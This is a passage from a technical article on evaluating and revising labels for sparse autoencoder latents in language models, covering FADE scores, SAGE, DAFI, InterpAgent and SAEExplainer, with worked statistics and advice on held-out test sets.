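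In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any latents in the first layers promote a coherent group of tokens, but over half do in the last layer, so failing to find an output pattern in an early layer is weak evidence that a latent has no clear function. Liu and Deng also found latents that strongly affect the next layer's attention, which controls how the model combines information from different tokens. Some of these latents may have no good label based on either the texts that activate them or the tokens they promote.

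### What FADE can separate

A researcher with thousands of labels can't investigate each one this closely. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, propose four automatic scores that help to sort them. (The full title asks "Why Bad Descriptions Happen to Good Features".)

*Clarity* compares texts that a language model writes from the label with random texts from a corpus. If $a_c$ is the latent's activation on a written text and $a_n$ its activation on a random one, then

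$$\text{Clarity} = \big|\,2\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big|$$

Clarity is high when the written texts activate the latent more strongly, so silent counterexamples lower it. (With sparse latents, both activations are often zero. If such ties count as half and random texts never activate the latent, Clarity equals the generation score.)

*Responsiveness* applies the same formula to corpus texts of various activation strengths. A language model rates how clearly each text expresses the label, and the method discards texts with the middle rating. *Purity* uses the same ratings but measures whether the strongly activating texts fit the label. It averages label recall over all possible activation thresholds, and counterexamples that activate the latent lower the score. *Faithfulness* measures how much more often the model under study writes about the labelled concept when researchers change the latent's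 value.

Low Clarity with high Responsiveness and Purity suggests an imprecise label. In one example, a unit responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Clarity is low because texts about trouser belts don't activate the unit. Purity is high because nearly every text that activates it contains "belt". Another unit's label describes its main pattern, but its Purity is low, which Puri and colleagues take as a sign that the unit is polysemantic.

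They tested 1,000 random units in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the same number from each Gemma Scope dictionary:

| Units | Source of labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 16,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 16,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
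| 65,000 latents | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 65,000 latents | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Latents have higher Purity than neurons but lower Clarity, so their labels tend to fit the texts that activate them but also fit texts that don't. Bad labels cause much of this problem. Relabeling the smaller dictionary, without changing its latents, raised average Clarity from 0.43 to 0.57. Clarity also depends on which language model writes the labels. It was 0.39 with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.61 with GPT-4o.

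The larger dictionary scored worse with both sets of labels. Puri and colleagues suggest that its concepts are finer and therefore harder to put into words. But larger dictionaries also tend to have less sensitive latents, which would lower Clarity even with ideal labels.

FADE's scores have a similar problem with individual latents. Absorption would also produce low Clarity with high Purity. For example, the "starts with S" latent could activate only on words that start with S but fail to activate on many of them. Low Purity can come from either a polysemantic latent or a label that is too narrow. FADE is therefore most useful for choosing which latents to investigate.

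Its judge can also overlook the same things as the labelling model. Puri and colleagues warn that a language model may describe a latent for a concept in English text as if it represented the concept in any language. If the same model then writes test texts only in English, it won't find the silent counterexamples in other languages.

### A "mathematics" latent that is silent on algebra

In an invented example, a latent labelled "mathematics" does not activate on passages about algebra. A second judge agrees that the passages are about mathematics, and longer contexts make no difference. Readers find the intruder 90% of the time, so the latent has a recognisable pattern.

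The next step is to test other branches of mathematics. If the latent activates on most geometry passages but almost never on arithmetic, statistics or calculus, "geometry" is a better label. Suppose instead that it activates on over 90% of passages from every branch except algebra, but on only 4% of algebra passages, and that its encoder score on algebra is well below zero. Then a TopK budget can't be the reason it rarely activates on algebra.

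The label could still be wrong. Algebra uses more letters and fewer numerals than arithmetic or statistics, so the latent might respond to numerals in technical text. A researcher could test this with algebra passages full of numerals and geometry passages with none. If the latent activates on the algebra passages but not the geometry ones, the label needs to change. If it does not activate on algebra even when numerals are present, absorption becomes more likely.

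Finding another latent that responds to algebra isn't enough to show absorption, because a dictionary could easily contain an algebra latent whatever the "mathematics" latent responds to. The researcher also needs to know whether the algebra latent carries the general direction for mathematics. To test this, they could train a probe on every branch of mathematics except algebra and then apply it to algebra passages. If the training data included algebra, the probe could learn to recognise algebra separately.

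The last step is to repeat the ablation test from the first-letter experiment. The researcher could ask the model which school subject a passage belongs to, set the algebra latent to zero, and see whether the model becomes less likely to answer "mathematics". These results would favour one explanation or the other:

| Test | Favours a wrong label | Favours absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Other branches | The latent is silent on several | The latent is silent only on algebra |
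| Passages with and without numerals | Activation follows the numerals | Activation follows the subject |
| Probe trained without algebra | Rejects algebra | Accepts algebra |
| Algebra latent's decoder direction | Unrelated to the probe's direction | Partly aligned with it |
| Setting the algebra latent to zero | Little effect on the answer "mathematics" | Large effect, which disappears after removing the probe's direction |

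The artificial data also provide the basis for one more test. Let $u$ be the general direction for mathematics and $v$ the part specific to algebra, again with length 1 and at right angles. An encoder that detects mathematics but ignores algebra could use the weights $u - v$. On an algebra passage with activation $u + v$, it gives $1 - 1 = 0$. Subtracting $v$ from the activation raises the result to 1, so the "mathematics" latent should activate. An encoder that detects only numerals should not respond to this change.

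If the tests point to absorption, the label "mathematics" still describes what the latent adds to the model's activation, because the latent's decoder direction represents mathematics in general. But "mathematics except algebra" would better predict when the latent is active.

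## Revising a label with its counterexamples

A counterexample can improve a label as well as refute it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its neuron labels scored higher when researchers asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measured the neurons' activations on them and revised the labels to fit the results. Newer systems repeat this in a loop, proposing a label, testing it, narrowing or widening it, and testing the new version. The loop can fix only errors of wording, so it won't help much if a latent doesn't activate because of absorption or a TopK budget.

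### Which edit to make

Silent counterexamples usually call for a narrower label and activating counterexamples for a broader one. The right edit also depends on what the counterexamples have in common:

| Counterexamples | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent texts that all lack something the activating texts have | Add a condition | "the word *stop*" becomes "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" |
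| Silent texts of one kind that is easy to name | Exclude that kind | "locks" becomes "locks in program code, not on doors" |
| Activating texts close to the label | Widen the label | "*so far*" becomes "*so far* or *thus far*" |
| Activating texts in a separate group | Add a second component | "buffers" becomes "buffers; also *buff* and Buffy" |
| Texts with nothing in common | Keep the label and report how often it fails | – |

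Most edits help one measure and hurt the other. A new component raises label recall, but it can lower precision by bringing in silent texts. The F1 score gives a simple rule for deciding whether the trade is worth it. With $F$ for the texts that fit the label and $A$ for those that activate the latent, as before, F1 is $2|F \cap A| / (|F| + |A|)$. Suppose that a new component adds $g$ texts that the label didn't already fit, and that a share $h$ of them activate the latent. Then

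$$\text{new F1} = \frac{2\,(|F \cap A| + hg)}{|F| + |A| + g}$$

This is higher than the old F1 exactly when $h$ is more than half of the old F1. If a label has an F1 of 0.60, a new component improves it when more than 30% of the added texts activate the latent. Likewise, removing a component raises F1 when the component's precision is less than half of the old F1. The earlier invented label with 16% precision had an F1 of 0.27, so removing any component with a precision below 13% would improve it, and one of its two components had a precision of about 1%.

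The rule holds only if the counts reflect ordinary text. In a test set where half of the passages activate the latent, $h$ will look much too high, and the rule will keep components that it should remove. Someone who needs high precision may also want a stricter cutoff than half of F1.

### From "n't" to "can't"

Han and colleagues automated the loop in SAGE, a system that uses GPT-5 for every role. GPT-5 first reads the ten passages that most strongly activate a latent and writes four competing explanations. For each explanation, it then writes a text that should activate the latent. The target model processes the text, and GPT-5 compares the measured activation with the prediction. It then chooses one of four actions:

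- *Accept* the explanation if the text activates the latent strongly, as predicted.
- *Reject* it if repeated tests fail.
- *Refine* it if the results match only partly, and write a new test for the new version.
- *Refute* the prediction if the result contradicts it, but keep the explanation and try a different text.

The name "refute" is misleading, because refuting an explanation leaves it in place. This keeps a bad test text from eliminating an explanation, but it also means that one clear counterexample isn't enough to change the label. The loop ends when GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every explanation, or when it runs out of turns. GPT-5 then combines the accepted explanations into a final label.

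For example, Neuronpedia had labelled one latent as negative contractions using "n't". In SAGE's second and tenth tests, the latent did not activate on texts with "won't" and "don't", and SAGE's final label describes it as a detector for the ending of "can't".

The two texts that didn't activate the latent rule out the broad label, but they are equally compatible with the narrower labels "can't", "can't and couldn't" and "ways of saying that something is impossible". A text with "couldn't" would test the second of these, and one with "cannot" or "unable to" would test the third. If the latent doesn't activate on any of them, "can't" is the best of the three labels. If it activates on "couldn't", the first revision made the label too narrow, and it needs widening.

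SAGE's label also includes the phrase "moderate activations with occasional spillover". No single text could refute this, because it doesn't specify where the spillover occurs. A revision should replace such a phrase with a specific pattern or delete it.

### Better at writing texts, slightly better at prediction

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on ten latents from each of four layers in three models. They compared its labels with Neuronpedia's, using GPT-5 to write both. Their generation score is stricter than usual, since a sentence counts as a success only if it exceeds half of the highest activation in the original ten passages. Their predictive accuracy is a simulation score on held-out passages with high, medium and low activations. Averaging over the four layers gives:

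| Model | Generation: Neuronpedia | Generation: SAGE | Prediction: Neuronpedia | Prediction: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The generation score rose most in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, from 0.12 to 0.67. That gain was measured on only ten latents, but the score rose in all 12 layers, so the general improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Predictive accuracy rose much less, from an average of 0.64 to 0.71 across the three models, and in one layer of Qwen3-4B it didn't rise at all.

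One reason for the difference is that the loop uses the same task as the generation score, which favours narrow labels. Predictive accuracy falls when a label misses activations, but it may also understate the benefit of narrowing. Passages chosen because they activate a "can't" latent rarely contain "won't", so the old, broader label makes few mistakes on them.

Starting with more explanations made little difference. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen.

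### Finding patterns that the label leaves out

SAGE is poorly suited to finding patterns that its explanations miss. It bases its test texts on those explanations, which come from the ten passages that activate the latent most strongly. If a second pattern accounts for 5% of a latent's strongest activations, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten passages contains it. A pattern that activates the latent only weakly won't appear in them. SAGE keeps several explanations at once, which helps when the ten passages contain more than one pattern. SAGE also prompts for negative controls, which are texts that shouldn't activate the latent, but a control reveals a missing pattern only if the text happens to contain that pattern.

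Near misses make this more likely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built a system called DAFI that writes texts that fit the label and similar texts that fall just outside it. It measures the share of the first group that activate the latent and the share of the second group that don't, and combines them:

$$S = \frac{2 \cdot \text{activating share} \cdot \text{silent share}}{\text{activating share} + \text{silent share}}$$

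Testing near misses makes it harder for a label that is too narrow to get a perfect score. For the label "*stop* after *don't*", an obvious near miss is "won't stop", which activates the latent and shows that the label should be broader. But the test overlooks patterns that are less similar to the label. Near misses for "buffers", for example, are unlikely to mention Buffy, so they probably won't show that the latent activates on that name too.

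On 100 latents of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% on this measure and SAGE 78.3%. The comparison favours DAFI because it revises each label until both shares reach at least 80% or it stops without reaching that level, while SAGE has a different objective. DAFI also recalculates the activation threshold each time it revises a label, so a revision could pass partly because the threshold changed. Keeping the threshold fixed would rule this out.

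DAFI also finds missing patterns by token probing, which puts every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The" followed by the token. This covers words that neither the label nor the strongest passages would suggest. When Liu and colleagues started from these results, the labels scored 72.7% before revision and 88.5% after it, compared with 82.1% and 91.4% for labels that started from Neuronpedia's passages. Token probing is therefore almost as good a starting point and needs no corpus, but it can't find a pattern that depends on a longer phrase.

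The most direct approach starts from the activations. In each round, a program would draw activating passages from a corpus, covering the full range of activation strengths, and a judge would remove those that fit the current label. The remaining passages are activating counterexamples. If several share a pattern, that pattern is a candidate for a new component of the label, and the F1 rule can be used to decide whether to add it. Huang and colleagues searched this way in their audit of neuron labels, but only to score the labels.

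### Four chances to beat the original label

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that compares several versions of a label in a loop. For each version, it writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. It ranks the versions on seven measures and averages the ranks. The measures are detection, fuzzing and surprisal scores, the similarity of embeddings, a language model's rating of the label, and two statistics for the difference in activation between activating texts and controls. The weakest measures guide the next revision. For example, a poor detection score suggests that the label is too broad.

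Revising a label with its counterexamples can correct a serious mistake. One latent's original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but texts written from that label activated the latent no more than the controls did. All four revisions added that the text is in informal French. Texts written from the best revision activated the latent 2.53 standard deviations more than the controls did.

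The same latent also shows how noisy the test is. One revision describes French colloquial expressions and syntax in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting. Another describes informal French syntax and colloquial phrases with a focus on the same topics. These labels mean almost the same thing, but the difference in activation was 2.24 standard deviations for the first and -0.72 for the second. InterpAgent probably wrote better test texts for one of them. Testing every version on the same texts would remove this source of error.

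Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined label ranked first for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on the language model. But each original label competed with four refined ones. If all five were equally good and the ranking were random, a refined label would come first 80% of the time:

| Language model | Latents | Original label first | Any refined label first | Average per refined label |
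|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% | 19.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 20.8% |

Gemini's result is almost exactly what chance would produce. For Claude, a refined label came first on 50 latents, compared with 48 expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first more than twice as often as a typical refined one.

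The 80% figure assumes that the four refined labels win or lose independently. But they often share most of their wording, as in the French example, so if one does well on a latent, the others probably do too. If the four always did equally well, the chance figure would be closer to 50%, and the results for Gemini and Claude would be evidence of a real improvement. We can't tell from the win rates alone which figure is more accurate.

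The results from individual rounds are also inconclusive. If each revision improved on the last, later versions should win more often. With Claude, the share of wins rose from 17% for the first revision to 23% for the fourth, a difference of only four latents. With Gemini in layer 13, the share fell from 27% to 13%. A clearer test would compare only the original and final labels, on texts the loop had never used.

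At least one of the seven measures may also favour vague labels. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando define their fuzzing score as how often a judge says that one or two randomly highlighted tokens in an activating text caused the activation. Random tokens usually don't cause it, so an exact label should lead the judge to say no, which lowers the score.

### Training a model to write labels that activate

SAGE and InterpAgent start again with every latent. *SAEExplainer* instead uses test results to train the model that writes the labels, so what it learns from one latent can improve its labels for others. This model, the explainer, doesn't read passages. It receives the latent's decoder direction, and it first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes several candidate labels for each of a new set of latents. Another language model writes a set of texts $T_e$ from each candidate $e$,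 and the candidate's score is the highest activation $a(t)$ on any of them:

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a(t)$$

The next step pairs the highest-scoring label for each latent with one that sounds plausible but scores clearly lower. Direct preference optimisation then trains the explainer on these pairs, making it more likely to write the better label and less likely to write the worse one. The researchers ran two rounds of this training and used the improved explainer to write the candidate labels for the second.

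The labels became more specific. One latent's label began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the latent. After the second round, the label mentioned shipbuilding and commissioning, the Royal Navy, and the cancellation and fate of ships. Every text written from that label activated the latent. Another label narrowed from HTML tags in general to the opening and closing tags for superscript.

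For the first of two layers tested in Llama 3.1 8B, the trained explainer's generation score was 58%, compared with 34% for the Neuronpedia default labels it had learned to imitate. Labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in the ordinary way scored 56%, so a stronger labelling model gave most of the improvement without any training on activations. The explainer's advantage over Claude's labels was larger in one layer of Gemma 2 27B, where the scores were 54% and 44%.

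The training score doesn't penalize missed patterns, and a single strongly activating text is enough for a high score, so it rewards labels that describe only the latent's strongest trigger. In one case, GPT-5's label was third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", and a text written from it didn't activate the latent. The trained explainer's label was film titles that include the word "Hates", and a text written from it activated the latent at four times its recorded maximum. This is good evidence against the first label, but it doesn't show whether the second covers most of what activates the latent. If the score also included the share of activating corpus passages that each candidate label fits, it would reward broader coverage.

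### When better labels score worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the SPAR research programme, found no overall gain from revising labels. They first checked 50 labels from Delphi, the labelling and scoring library by Paulo and colleagues, for latents of Gemma 2 2B, and judged 19 faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the inputs of latents that are easier to describe by their output, and two were wrong. The other three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words to list weekday markers and time ranges when 14 would have been enough.

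They then built an agent to correct such faults. It could draw passages from every level of activation, write texts intended as counterexamples to its current label, and steer the model with the latent. It did well on some of the faulty labels. For example, Delphi had attributed one latent's activations to the word "on", but the agent found that the latent responds to nouns about television.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also had interpretability researchers write labels by hand, using Neuronpedia's tools. On the 27 latents with labels from all three sources, the average scores were:

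| Label written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human labels the best of the three by the criteria they set, such as covering edge cases and stating clear limits. They offer two explanations for the low scores. Many latents may have no pattern that a short label can capture, because of splitting, absorption or polysemanticity, which would limit the scores of every method. Or exact labels may score lower because their qualifications are hard for a language model to apply.

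There is some evidence for a ceiling on how well labels can score. The best label from any source scored 91.6% on average for latents that activate mostly on one token, and 76.7% for those whose activations were spread most widely over different tokens. Each group had only five latents, but the decline makes sense because a varied latent is harder to describe.

A ceiling can't explain why the human labels scored 16 points lower than Delphi's on the same latents. In one case, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, that the latent activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59%. Every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the human one, so a judge that applied both correctly would have given them similar scores, unless many of the silent passages contained "thus far" or "to date". The difference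 must come mostly from the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Another human label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection, although it had predicted activations well in manual tests. A latent with no clear pattern would push the score towards 50%, so a score this far below 50% also suggests that the judge misread the label. For a third latent, the human label described the word that the model would write next. Detection only tests whether a label identifies the texts that activate the latent, so such a label is unlikely to score well, however accurate it is.

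A small experiment could separate the two explanations by having people use the exact labels to predict activations on the same passages. If they succeeded where the language model failed, the problem would be the scorer, and if they failed too, it would be the latents or the labels.

On one latent, the agent tested four theories in five rounds and then rephrased its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain, without investigating the latent further. In several other runs, it found a correct label and then revised it into a worse one. Steering could have revealed which latents are best described by their output, but the agent rarely used it because it didn't improve the scores. A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several labelling strategies and keeping the highest-scoring label.

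Much of the gain from this kind of search can be luck. If 45 versions of a label all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is scored on its own sample of 200 passages, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points and the best will average about 86%. Using the same passages for every version reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because the judge's answers also change with the wording.

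### Separate texts and a word limit

The remedy is to use three sets of texts, each for only one purpose. The first is for finding counterexamples, by any method. The second is for choosing between revised labels, and a researcher can reuse it many times. The third is for the final test, and nobody should look at the results on it until the label is final. If the label does badly, the researcher can revise it, but the new version will need a new test set. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar separation to test how well AI agents find latents for given concepts. It hides a reserved set of texts from the agents until they submit their choice.

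For labels, reserving whole documents works better than reserving individual passages. Measuring a label's precision requires passages that fit the final label, which isn't known until the revisions end. A researcher can then draw those passages from the reserved documents, along with activating passages of every strength to measure recall. Keeping each document in one set also prevents near copies of a passage from appearing in both the revision and the test. If the test includes generated texts, a different language model should write them.

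The final test should compare the new label with the original on passages that fit exactly one of them, since only these can show a difference. For the change from "n't" to "can't", these are passages with other negative contractions and no "can't". If almost none of them activate the latent, the narrower label is better. If a large share do, the loop has narrowed the label too much, perhaps because the language model kept writing "won't" and "don't" and never tried other negative contractions.

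Labels need a length limit because a revision loop can always make a label fit the search texts by listing more exceptions. SAGE's label for one latent in Qwen3-4B names the word "amnesty", then adds "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", and excludes "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster". This label may be accurate, but it reads like a record of the tests and gives little idea of what the latent would do on a new word. Long labels also make comparisons unfair, because they can raise the generation score but confuse a judge and lower the detection score.

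Parkhamchuk and Payne wanted labels of one or two short sentences. Whatever the limit, researchers should set it before the search and apply it to every version of the label, including the original. The limit leaves room for only the most important edits. In the earlier weekday example, excluding abbreviations such as "Thurs." would raise the label's precision from 97% to about 99%. But the label missed 59% of the passages that activate the latent, and many of those mention months or dates. If there is room for only one change, it should add months and dates, provided the added passages activate the latent often enough to pass the F1 rule. The exception for abbreviations can go in a note next to the label, along with how often it occurs.
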